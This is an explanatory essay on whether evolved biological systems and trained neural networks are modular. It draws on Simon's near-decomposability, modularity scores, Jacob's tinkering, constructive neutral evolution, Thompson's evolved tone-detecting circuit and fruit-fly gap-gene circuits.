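# Whether evolved organisms and trained neural networks are modular

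## What a module is and how modularity is measured

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work nearly independently. Each of these parts, called a module, does an identifiable job, and its components interact strongly with one another but weakly with the rest of the system. A car's starter motor is a module, and so, more or less, is a kidney. Biologists have long used modularity to explain how an organism can change one trait without damaging the others. Researchers who study artificial neural networks are interested in it because people might be able to understand a modular network one piece at a time.

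It is an open question whether trained networks are modular. Nobody designs the internal organization of a trained network or a fly. Training and natural selection both keep changes that improve performance, whether or not they make the system more modular.

An artificial neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the sum. Engineers usually set the weights by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which direction to change each weight to lower the error, shifts each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats. People who want to imitate evolution instead use a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of designs, copies the better ones with random mutations, discards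 the rest and repeats. To learn what a part of a network does, researchers often ablate it, which means removing it or replacing its activity with something uninformative, and see what fails.

### Near-decomposability

Most later work on modules goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In Simon's example, a building has outside walls that insulate perfectly and walls between rooms that insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Each cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

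One can write this as a table with an entry for every pair of cubicles, giving the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles of each room are listed next to each other, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In any system with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, for example, one thermometer reading per room is enough. This makes the system easy to describe, because an account of what happens in one room can leave out the details inside the others.

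Simon also offered a reason to expect such systems in nature. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in a single run and has to start over if he is interrupted. The other makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, then joins those in tens, so an interruption loses him only the sub-assembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon did not treat this figure as a biological estimate, but he thought that complex things that evolve from simple ones will mostly have stable parts, because those without them take too long to appear.

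The argument applies poorly to gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights together from the first step rather than joining finished pieces. Simon himself raised the more general worry that complex systems without this layered structure might "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". If so, the world looks modular partly because people overlook the systems that aren't.

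### Wiring and work

Simon's building example involves only heat, but a network has both connections and tasks, and it can be modular in either. A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense within groups and sparse between them. It is functionally modular if its parts do different things, so that removing one part harms some tasks and spares others. Wiring is much easier to map than function, but the two kinds of modularity do not always go together.

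In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half and an adjustable number between them. Each half received its own handwritten digit as input. The network had to output one digit or the other, depending on whether the two were both odd, both even, or mixed. The obvious way to divide this task is for each half to identify its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

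Three tests then measured how far each half had specialised. The first trained a small new readout on each half to see which digit could be identified from it, the second located the weights most useful for recognising a given digit, and the third checked how much a half's activity changed when only the other half's digit changed. On the first and third tests, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections were in place. On the second, it rose substantially from about 11% downwards. The 1% figure is less odd given that two groups of 100 neurons allow 10,000 connections in each direction, so 1% still leaves 100 connections to carry the one bit the task needs.

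Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the exercise with halves of 25 neurons and added an ablation test. Specialisation again rose sharply only when the wiring between the halves was extremely sparse. These are toy networks, and the 1% threshold may not hold for larger ones, but they show that sparse wiring between two groups of neurons does not guarantee that the groups perform different functions.

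The gap genes of the fruit fly are an opposite case. This small set of genes switch each other on and off in the early embryo and mark out where its body segments will form. Four of them regulate each other so densely that their wiring has no clusters. In *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019) deleted these genes one at a time from a mathematical model of the network, fitted to measurements from real embryos. Three of the deletions each left a particular stretch of the embryo unharmed. For instance, deleting *knirps* did not affect the stretch from 35% to 47% of the way along the body, and deleting *hunchback* did not affect the stretch from 61% to 75%.

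A circuit of three genes remains in each stretch. The circuit towards the front keeps the boundaries of gene activity in place, the one towards the rear makes them drift forwards, and the middle one is at the transition between these two behaviours. The circuits do different jobs but share genes. *Krüppel* belongs to all three circuits, and each of the other three genes belongs to two. These results call for some caution because the deletions were made in a model, not in living embryos. Still, flies are probably not unusual in this respect. *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits* (Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues, 2017) reports a computer search for small gene circuits that can switch between two functions. In many of the circuits found, both functions depend on every gene.

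### Scoring the wiring

For structure, at least, there is a standard number. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed a score called Q for any given division of a network into groups, and by 2009 the survey *Community detection in graphs* (2009) could describe it as by far the most used measure of its kind. In its common form it reads:

Q = sum over modules of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

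Here L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number of connections with both ends inside the module, and d is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of connections attached to it. The term l/L is the share of all connections that lie inside the module. This share can't serve as a score on its own, because putting every node into one group raises it to 100%. The term (d/2L)² corrects for this. A network with L connections has 2L connection ends, of which d belong to the module. If the ends were paired at random, the chance that both ends of a connection fell inside the module would be (d/2L)². Q is the sum, over all modules, of the actual share minus the share expected by chance.

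A network of two triangles joined by a single connection has three connections in each triangle and one between them, so L = 7. If each triangle is treated as a module, each has l = 3. Two of its corners have two connections each, and the corner joined to the other triangle has three, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.429 − 0.25 = 0.179, and the two together give Q = 0.357.

Other divisions of the six nodes have a lower Q. If the node at one end of the bridge is grouped with the other triangle instead of its own, Q falls to 0.122, and if all six nodes are in one group, Q is zero. To find the modules of an unfamiliar network, a program searches for the division with the highest Q.

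A Q of zero means that there are no more links within groups than expected by chance, and the theoretical maximum is 1. Newman and Girvan reported that networks with real communities usually fall between about 0.3 and 0.7. One network they tested was the friendships in a university karate club that later split over fees. Dividing the network into two groups gave a Q of around 0.4, and the groups matched the club's two factions almost perfectly.

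Raw values of Q are hard to compare between networks, though. The search always returns some division, even for a network wired at random, and the best division of a random network can score well above zero by luck. The ceiling moves too. As Béna and Goodman note, a division into g groups of equal size can't score above 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) gives the usual remedy, a normalised score:

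Qm = (Qreal − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qreal is the network's own score, Qrand is the average score of random networks, and Qmax is the highest score attainable. The following two examples use invented values for Qrand and Qmax. If random networks comparable to the two triangles averaged 0.20 and the highest attainable score was 0.50, Qm would be 0.157/0.30, or about 0.52, roughly halfway from chance to the maximum. A different network with the same Qreal of 0.357, but a Qrand of 0.33 and a Qmax of 0.80, would have a Qm of only about 0.06. Some researchers estimate Qmax, while others use the highest score among their random networks, which allows a strongly modular network to score above 1. Simulated circuits that had evolved under changing goals were among the first systems to be scored with Qm.

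Q does not measure function, however it is normalised. Béna and Goodman's two-halved networks could score 0.35, almost the same as the two triangles and 70% of the networks' maximum of 0.5, while showing little or no specialisation. On two of the three tests, specialisation began to rise only once Q passed 0.49.

### Grouping neurons by what they do

One way round this is to cluster neurons by how similar their functions are, rather than by their wiring. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, showed how much the result depends on how similarity is defined. An upstream definition counts two neurons as similar if the same inputs drive them, and a downstream definition does so if they have the same effects on the network's output or its error. The researchers applied eight measures, four of each sort, to 249 small networks trained to read handwritten digits.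 For each measure, they built a table of similarities between all the neurons in a layer and searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Grouping a layer's neurons by what feeds them therefore gives different modules from grouping them by what they affect. Untrained networks showed the same split, and training narrowed it slightly, so training isn't the cause.

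Lange and colleagues also trained these networks with dropout, a method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Dropout raised Q more than anything else they tried, although they had expected it to spread functions out and so lower Q. It raised Q by making neurons near-copies of each other, and near-copies cluster strongly even when the clusters don't do separate jobs. The networks had layers of 64 neurons and were trained on a task that may have no modular solution, so the size of either effect in a large modern network is unknown, but the ambiguity in the word "function" applies to networks of any size.

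### What a component-wise explanation needs

Component-wise explanation means explaining a whole by stating what each part does and how the parts' effects combine. A high score on any one measure isn't enough to license it. Three things have to hold:

1. The system splits into parts.
2. Each part has a job that stays the same across contexts.
3. The parts' effects combine predictably.

The parts need not be neurons or clusters of neurons. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions of activity, which is called superposition. If such a network can be usefully divided, the parts will share neurons.

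Requiring a module to have a stable job is a strict requirement. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term functional specialisation when a function "consistently" recruits only one part of a system. A part that handles dates in one sentence and rhymes in the next has no single job, however cleanly it separates from its neighbours. Verd and colleagues point out that studying part of a network on its own means assuming that its surroundings hardly alter its behaviour, and that even very simple gene circuits often break this assumption. In the later experiments of Béna and Goodman, the degree of specialisation changed from moment to moment as inputs arrived and the halves exchanged signals.

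To judge how effects combine, Lange and colleagues borrow a test from the engineer Hod Lipson. It measures how much the system's performance depends on a given part, and then how much that dependence changes with things outside the part. In calculus this is a second derivative, ∂²L/∂a∂b, where L now stands for the network's error and a and b for the activity of two parts. Where it is zero, a small change to one part has the same effect whatever small change the other undergoes, so the two effects add. Effects can also combine predictably without adding. If an alarm sounds only when two sensors both trip, the sensors' effects aren't additive, but one short rule covers every case. A researcher who doesn't know the rule can be misled. If two neurons are near-copies, either can replace the other, so removing one does no harm but removing both breaks the task. A researcher who ablates one neuron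 at a time will conclude that neither matters.

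## How evolution by tinkering produces kludges

Natural selection doesn't follow a plan, so the parts it produces need not have clearly defined functions. François Jacob's *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977) is the classic account of what to expect instead. Jacob, a French geneticist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on how cells control their genes, objected to the common comparison between natural selection and an engineer.

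Jacob gave three reasons why natural selection does not work like an engineer. An engineer works from a plan, has materials and machines made for the job, and, if he is any good, produces something close to the best that the technology of his day allows. Natural selection has no plan, works on whatever the organism already has, and often produces something far from perfect. One of Jacob's examples, taken from Darwin, is the bee whose sting kills it.

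Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes something workable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard. He took the comparison from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had pointed out that none of a tinkerer's materials has a fixed function. An old bicycle wheel can become a roulette wheel, and a broken chair can become the cabinet of a radio. The product is usually called a kludge, which is a working solution patched together from parts not made for the purpose.

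### Jacob's cases

The lung is an example of this tinkering. Following the biologist Ernst Mayr, Jacob traced it to freshwater fish living in stagnant pools with too little oxygen. These fish began to swallow air and absorb oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus, the tube that carries food to the stomach. A larger surface absorbed more oxygen, so selection favoured fish with pouches in the wall, and over many generations the pouches grew into lungs.

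Tinkerers who face the same problem tend to end up with different solutions, and Jacob saw the same thing in eyes. Eyes have evolved many times, using at least three principles (pinhole, lens and multiple tubes). The octopus eye and the human eye both use a lens and work in almost exactly the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in the octopus and away from it in vertebrates. This difference comes from what each lineage had to work with, not from the demands of seeing.

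Jacob thought tinkering was most apparent in molecules. The chance that a random string of amino acids will make a working protein is practically zero, so new proteins have to come from old ones. Usually, an error first leaves an organism with two copies of a gene. One copy can keep its original function while mutations build up in the other, which occasionally gains a new one. This would explain why proteins with different functions often share long stretches of sequence.

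The example most relevant to modularity is a set of defence processes in the blood: clotting, inflammation and complement (a group of proteins that helps the immune system attack microbes). Each process involves about ten proteins, all initially inactive. Once activated, the first protein cuts the second at a particular point, a product of that cut cuts the third, and so on. The fragments also switch other steps on or off, and sometimes act in another chain or in a completely different process. Each chain is a fair candidate for a module, but a researcher who studied clotting alone would miss some of what the clotting proteins do.

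Jacob added that biologists generally can't predict what such fragments will be or what they will affect, so they have to find, purify and analyse them. He held more generally that one can explain a system's properties from those of its components but can't deduce them. On this view, biologists can still explain a system by its components, but only after studying it.

### Parts with two jobs

In co-option, a part that arose for one job takes on another. When the new job replaces the old one, as when a leg becomes a wing, the part may have an odd shape but still has one main function. Explaining a system part by part gets harder when a part keeps both jobs.

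A part can take on a second job gradually. If it happens to have a slight side effect that is useful, selection favours variants that strengthen that effect, and in time the organism depends on the part for both jobs. Selection then tends to remove any mutation that improves one job but harms the other too much, so the part may never become especially good at either. The fly gene *Krüppel* is similarly constrained, however it evolved, because it belongs to three overlapping circuits and a change to it can disturb all three.

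Tinkering merges functions in some cases and separates them in others. In the air-swallowing fish, one tube at first both carried food and absorbed oxygen, so any change to its wall could affect both functions. Once the fish had pouches, these could grow larger and richer in blood vessels without interfering much with swallowing. Gene duplication can also separate the two jobs of a single protein, because each copy is then free to specialise in one.

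### Parts that become necessary without being useful

Co-option depends on the second job being worth something. In 1999 the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus described a process, constructive neutral evolution, that produces new dependencies without any benefit at all. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, set out how it works:

1. An organism acquires something it could do without, such as a second copy of a gene or a chance attachment between two proteins.
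2. Another part suffers a mutation that would normally be harmful. The extra part happens to cover for the defect, so the mutation does little or no harm.
3. Selection doesn't remove the mutation, and it spreads through the population by luck. This is likelier in small populations, where chance has more influence.
4. The extra part is now indispensable, because losing it would expose the defect. Selection removes organisms that lose it.

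Mutations that break things are much more common than mutations that repair them, so the process runs forwards more easily than backwards. Material for the first step is also plentiful. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* reports about 1.3 million known pairwise interactions among the roughly 20,000 human proteins, and some interactions between proteins make no difference to fitness.

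Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues use a clock to illustrate how tinkering can produce a kludge. A central gear draws power from a battery and turns the gears for the hours, minutes and seconds. Someone adds a gear that has its own power supply and makes no difference to how the clock runs. Later the central gear develops a fault and loses power, but the clock keeps going on power from the new gear. Removing the new gear would now stop the clock, so a researcher who ablated it would rightly conclude that the clock depends on it. But the clock keeps time no better than it did before the gear was added.

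Cells may contain many such gears. The ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, has 73 subunits in the mitochondria of yeast and 126 in those of trypanosomes, a group of single-celled parasites. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues think the additional complexity most probably brings no new function, but they concede that most proposed examples of the process are speculative. Researchers would ideally have the simpler ancestor to test whether it worked just as well.

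### Rebuilding an ancestor

Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, rebuilt ancestral proteins from the V-ATPase, a pump that moves protons across membranes and so makes compartments inside the cell acidic. Part of the pump is a rotating ring of proteins. In animals and most other organisms with complex cells, the ring consists of two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi have a third kind, Vma11, and their pump fails if any of the three is missing. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that was duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, roughly 800 million years ago.

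The researchers tested the obvious guess that the third protein improved the ring. They compared 139 present-day proteins from the family and used a statistical method to infer the most probable sequences of their ancestors. They then synthesised the ancestral genes and put them into yeast that lacked one or more of its own ring genes. Yeast without a working pump can't grow when calcium chloride levels are high, so growth showed whether the ancestral proteins could replace the missing ones.

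The protein from before the duplication could replace either Vma3 or Vma11, and it partly restored growth in yeast that lacked both. Together with the ancestral form of Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that had lost all three of its own ring proteins. The old ring with two kinds of protein could thus do the work of the modern ring with three. After the duplication, the early forms of Vma3 and Vma11 could each replace their modern counterpart but not the other protein.

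Each protein in the ring touches a neighbour on each side, and the two sides of Vma16 are different. The researchers tethered each ancestral protein to one side of Vma16 or the other and checked whether the yeast still grew. The protein from before the duplication worked on both sides. Early Vma3 worked only on the clockwise side, and early Vma11 only on the anticlockwise side. Each no longer fitted on the side where the other still did, so the ring needed both to close.

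Very few mutations are enough to start this process. Between the duplication and the last common ancestor of fungi, the Vma3 line acquired 25 amino-acid changes and the Vma11 line acquired 31. When researchers put one of the Vma11 line's changes into the original protein, that protein could no longer replace Vma3. One change from the Vma3 line greatly weakened the original protein's ability to replace Vma11 but did not eliminate it, so other mutations must have contributed.

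Just after the duplication, the two copies were identical, and a fungus could have lost either without harm. It now needs both, although the ring still does the same work. Joseph Thornton, who led the study, described such machines as "cobbled together during evolution by tinkering, degradation, and good luck", according to the University of Chicago's *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012).

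The experiment tested growth in calcium chloride, where the ring is known to matter, so Vma11 could still bring some benefit in other conditions. The paper also wrongly assumes that the ring has six proteins. *Structural and Functional Diversity of Two ATP-Driven Plant Proton Pumps* gives ten, with eight copies of Vma3 in yeast and one each of Vma11 and Vma16. This changes the number of Vma3 copies but does not affect the argument about the two sides of Vma16. The fungal case does not seem to be unique. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* (2020) reports at least eight other duplications, in separate lineages, that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11.

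The duplication made the ring's parts more specialised, because Vma11 now fits in only one place. The ring is still no easier to divide by function, since removing either of the resulting proteins stops the same pump.

### Proteins that can no longer separate

The same kind of lock-in can preserve a connection between two copies of one protein. In *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes*, Hochberg, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied receptors that switch genes on when a steroid hormone binds to them. Some of these receptors, including those for oestrogen, form pairs. The researchers rebuilt an ancient receptor and found that it worked the same way whether paired or single. The pairing has nonetheless lasted for about 450 million years, according to UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020).

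Some amino acids are oily and avoid water. Proteins usually fold with these on the inside, and if mutations put too many on the outside, the protein becomes unstable or clumps together. Selection therefore keeps the outside of a single protein fairly free of them. But where two proteins meet, their surfaces are hidden from water, so the oily amino acids that mutation tends to supply can build up there without doing harm. Once enough have accumulated, the proteins can't separate without exposing an oily patch. In a related family of receptors that don't pair up this way, a tail on the same protein covers the corresponding surface, which is also a kludge.

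Hochberg and colleagues also found signs of this ratchet in most of the hundreds of families of protein complexes they examined. A later analysis, *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* (2023), also concluded that joining up probably adds no biochemical function in a significant fraction of complexes made from copies of one protein. It found that amino acids on the two sides of the join tend to evolve together, probably because selection still favours correct assembly, so a useless connection can look well designed.

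Locking-in does not always happen, however. In *Entrenchment and contingency in neutral protein evolution with epistasis*, Schmelkin, Carnevale and colleagues (2025) simulated single proteins evolving under selection that kept their fitness steady, and the preferred amino acid at each position changed surprisingly little. Added complexity can also be beneficial. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, consists of four protein chains. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues cite a reconstruction of its history in which the first pairing may have been neutral, but the step from two chains to four immediately brought useful new properties.

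### Whether tinkering works against modules

A tinkerer can only reuse a part if it still works after he has moved it. A bicycle wheel makes a decent roulette wheel because it spins just as well without the bicycle. If evolution creates by recombining existing parts, as Jacob held, then at least some of those parts must be fairly independent of their surroundings, so evolved systems can't be entirely tangled.

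Jacob's own evidence suggests that evolution can reuse some parts in very different animals. He noted that all vertebrates are built from at most about 200 types of cell, such as muscle and nerve cells, and differ mainly in the number and arrangement of these cells. He also thought that mammals had diverged mostly through changes in when and where they make much the same proteins. A few years later, biologists found a standard stretch of DNA, the homeobox, in genes that control body plans in animals from flies to humans. This is good evidence of both tinkering and the reuse of parts. According to the encyclopedia entry *“Evolution and Tinkering” (1977), by Francois Jacob*, many biologists had at first thought Jacob's essay blatantly obvious, but started citing it because of discoveries like this one.

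The systems biologist Uri Alon accepted in his essay *Biological networks: the tinkerer as an engineer* (2003) that evolution tinkers, but argued that the networks of interacting genes and proteins in cells share several features with good engineering. They are modular, they keep working when the amounts of their components vary, and they use the same few small wiring patterns repeatedly. Alon suggested that modules help when conditions change, because an organism can adapt by rearranging working parts, whereas a design in which everything depends on everything else is hard to alter. Computer experiments with varying goals later tested this suggestion.

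Transcription networks are the connections through which genes switch one another on and off. In distantly related species, these networks have more genes than seem necessary, many overlapping connections and a lot of apparent redundancy. In *Making Sense of Transcription Networks* (2015), Sorrells and Johnson argue that this pattern may be common simply because it is easy for evolution to reach, rather than because it is useful. For instance, a new connection between two genes can arise readily and be hard to lose later.

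The fungal ring shows why it is risky to treat a recurring pattern as a sign of good design, as Alon did. A similar split has apparently happened many times, and in fungi it brought no detectable improvement. However, redundancy that looks pointless in the laboratory may matter in the wild. Michel Morange (2013), in *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, argues that the supposed limits of evolution mostly reflect the limits of biologists' knowledge, and he doubts that there is a clear line between engineers and tinkerers.

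Both sides may be partly right about different organisms. Many of Alon's examples come from bacteria, which tend to have very large populations. Selection is stronger relative to chance in large populations, so useless connections should spread less easily. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note that the molecular machines of bacteria are often streamlined compared with those of animals and plants.

A kludge may or may not be modular. The lung began as a piece of throat, but it is now about as modular as the kidney, and its function can be explained without mentioning its origin. The clotting proteins form a recognisable unit, but they also interact with neighbouring systems. The fungal ring has specialised parts that are useless without one another. Gradient descent also lacks a plan, and each step can only adjust the weights left by the previous one, but Jacob's argument alone isn't enough to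 predict which of these examples a trained network will resemble. The network could also be less modular than any of them, since a genetic algorithm has already produced an electronic circuit that is hard to divide into parts.

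## Evolved circuits that do not divide into parts

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in which a genetic algorithm configured a chip made of a grid of small cells, whose functions and connections a computer can reset. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell two tones apart by holding its output at one steady voltage while it received a tone of 1 kilohertz (a thousand cycles a second) and at another while it received one of 10 kilohertz.

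This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson didn't provide one. The algorithm could use only a ten-by-ten block of cells in one corner of the chip, and each cell could connect only to its immediate neighbours. A cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. The cells therefore had to respond to time differences about 100,000 times longer than their reaction time.

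### A tone detector with disconnected cells

The population consisted of 50 designs, each encoded as a string of 1,800 bits. The computer loaded each design onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. It scored the design by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones, with no reward for a tidy layout.

None of the 50 initial random designs showed any ability. By generation 220, the best design was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson studied the best circuit of generation 5,000, which gave 0 volts for the slow tone and 5 volts for the fast one.

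Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the wires back from the output and eliminated about half of the circuit because it had no way to affect the result. Next, he ran an ablation test in which a program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant value, and left the clamp in place if the circuit still worked as well as before. By his count, the circuit needed only 32 cells.

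However, some of the cells that the program couldn't clamp without harming performance had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of those in the top left corner only added stray pulses or a short delay. Clamping one at the bottom right severely damaged performance, although no other cell received the result it computed. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a wiring diagram.

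The ablation program also wrongly clamped several cells in the top left corner, because each had an effect too small for the program to detect. With all of them clamped, the combined damage was obvious. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Anyone who ablates parts of a neural network could make the same mistake.

Since the circuit relied on the physics of the chip, it also depended on the chip's surroundings. During the run, the chip's case had stayed between about 26°C and 36°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the fast tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the slow tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts.

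He also moved the final population to a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. In later tests on a second chip of the same model, the circuit also performed worse but did not fail completely.

A follow-up investigation explained much of how the circuit works. The investigators first drew the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates, which formed three linked groups. In this diagram, two of the groups settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second after the incoming wave goes high, and stay there until it drops. The third group, a loop that holds the output steady, is also inactive during that time. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the wave drops, the output is correct for the length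 of the pulse that has just ended, even though nothing in the circuit seems to measure that length. The pulse lasts 500 millionths of a second for the slow tone and 50 millionths for the fast one.

The researchers looked for hidden activity by probing the circuit and measuring its power consumption, and found none. They simulated the circuit as a digital system and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could tell the tones apart. They learned more from an early ancestor of the circuit, the first design in the run that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been.

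The final circuit does something similar internally. When a pulse ends, one group of cells starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two groups turn the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady output. The disconnected cells lie on or next to the path between the groups. Clamping them seems to change the delays of signals passing nearby, since changing these delays in a simulation caused similar faults.

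The circuit can thus be partly divided, and each of the three groups has a describable role. But the investigators never established how the oscillating group retains a trace of the pulse's length while it is inactive. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip. A list of what the cells compute would therefore omit the step that measures time, which is the circuit's purpose.

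Without solving this, they could still answer the practical question of whether such a strange circuit might suddenly misbehave after working for months. That is very unlikely, because every high half of the input wave resets the whole circuit to the same fixed state.

### One wiring pattern, two kinds of behaviour

The gap genes of the fruit fly are hard to divide into separate parts for a different reason. The diagram shows all their influences on each other, but it has no clusters, and the same gene takes part in different behaviour in different places in the embryo. Verd and colleagues therefore looked for modules in the network's behaviour. They defined a dynamical module as a group of connected genes that together produce a recognisable kind of behaviour, and one gene can belong to several modules.

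At this stage of development, the fly embryo has many nuclei, each containing the same genes. The concentrations of the four gap proteins can summarise the state of a nucleus. These concentrations move towards states called attractors, much as a ball rolls down into a valley.

In the front part of the embryo's trunk, the landscape has several valleys. Nuclei that start in different places can head for different valleys, so neighbouring nuclei can keep different genes active, and the boundary between them stays fixed. Further back, there is only one valley, and the ball follows a curved path down that takes each nucleus through a fixed succession of active genes. Nuclei nearer the tail are further along in this succession, so the boundaries move forwards through the embryo even though the nuclei stay where they are. These two kinds of behaviour are called dynamical regimes. In the fruit fly,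 one changes to the other 52% of the way along the body.

The model behind this picture has one equation for each protein in each nucleus:

rate of change of g = R·φ(u) − λ·g

Here g is the protein's concentration, R is its maximum rate of production and λ is its rate of decay. The term u is a weighted sum of the concentrations of the proteins that regulate the gene, plus a constant. A protein's weight is positive if it switches the gene on and negative if it switches the gene off. The function φ is an S-shaped curve that turns u into a number between 0 and 1. A gene in this model is much like an artificial neuron, except that its output builds up and decays over time.

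Removing genes from the model one at a time had left a circuit of three genes in each stretch of the embryo. All three circuits have the same wiring. Two of the genes strongly repress each other, and a weaker loop of repression runs through all three genes. Strong mutual repression works like a switch, since whichever gene gets ahead keeps the other off. The loop favours a succession in which each gene gives way to the next. Which behaviour appears depends on the strengths of the connections and on proteins the mother placed in the egg.

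To test whether these circuits were modules, Verd and colleagues simulated each one alone, with the maternal proteins as input, and compared it with the full model. The small circuits reproduced the paths of the full model well from 35% to 63% of the way along the body. The middle circuit, which lacks the gene *giant*, also switched regime at 52%, as the full model does. Behind 63%, the simulations no longer matched because the rear circuit did not move on to the last part of the succession. The researchers suggest that a fourth circuit may be needed there, but most of the region where it would act lies outside the part of the body their model covers.

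Even where the paths matched, the landscapes sometimes differed. In the rear half, the full model has a valley that makes the ball spiral. The small circuits mostly have an ordinary valley that moves as the maternal proteins change, and the ball's path curves because it follows the moving valley. Two different mechanisms produced nearly the same behaviour, so matching behaviour alone doesn't prove that a researcher has isolated the full network's mechanism.

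A better reason to take these modules seriously is that they help to explain differences between species. In a scuttle fly, *Megaselia abdita*, the moving boundaries extend much further forward than in the fruit fly, to about 40% of the way along the body. A change in the maternal protein Bicoid, which helps to set the position of the switch in the model, probably doesn't explain this. The scuttle fly's Bicoid probably extends further back than the fruit fly's, which should push the switch backwards.

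In the model, making *Krüppel* repress *hunchback* more strongly moves the switch forwards, and genetic evidence suggests that this repression is stronger in the scuttle fly. That change is enough to switch the middle circuit, which is already close to the point at which its behaviour changes. The front circuit is far from that point and switches only if at least two of its connections become stronger. This would explain why the extent of the moving region has changed readily in evolution while the basic order of the gene stripes has hardly changed. A list of genes couldn't explain this, because both species have the same four. However, the models of the scuttle fly weren't good enough to compare the two landscapes directly, so the explanation remains a prediction.

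### How common indivisible circuits are

Many gene circuits can produce several behaviours from one wiring pattern, as the gap genes do. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2015) examined nearly 17 million circuits of three genes, treating each gene as either on or off. Such circuits have 104 possible wiring patterns. Every pattern could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 of them could perform more than a hundred, depending on how the genes combined their inputs. We can therefore infer little about what a circuit does from which genes are connected.

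This doesn't settle whether a circuit with two functions contains a separate part for each. Jiménez and colleagues tested that directly, with circuits of only two genes. They simulated a row of 33 cells, each containing the same circuit, in which one gene could send signals to neighbouring cells. The circuits had to produce two patterns that occur in real embryos. In lateral induction, gene activity spreads from a cell in the middle to the rest of the row. In lateral inhibition, active cells suppress their neighbours, so that active and inactive cells alternate along the row.

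The researchers tested all 1,200 possible wirings of such a circuit, trying ten million random sets of connection strengths and other settings for each. They found that 584 wirings could produce lateral induction, 632 could produce lateral inhibition, and 258 could do both. To switch between the two, those 258 had to change the strength of some of their connections.

The next, stricter test required the wiring and connection strengths to be identical for both patterns, with only the background activity of one gene allowed to differ. Seventy-two wirings passed, with a total of 1,130 working sets of settings out of about 12 billion tried. Thirteen of the 72 were minimal, and the others were more complicated versions of those 13.

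To see whether these circuits could be divided, the researchers compared them with the simplest circuits that produce only one of the patterns. Some of the two-function circuits, which they call hybrids, contain a simple circuit for each pattern. The two simple circuits share genes and may share connections, but one can still identify the connections responsible for lateral induction and those responsible for lateral inhibition. The landscapes also support this division, because when a hybrid produces either pattern, its valleys are arranged as in the corresponding simple circuit.

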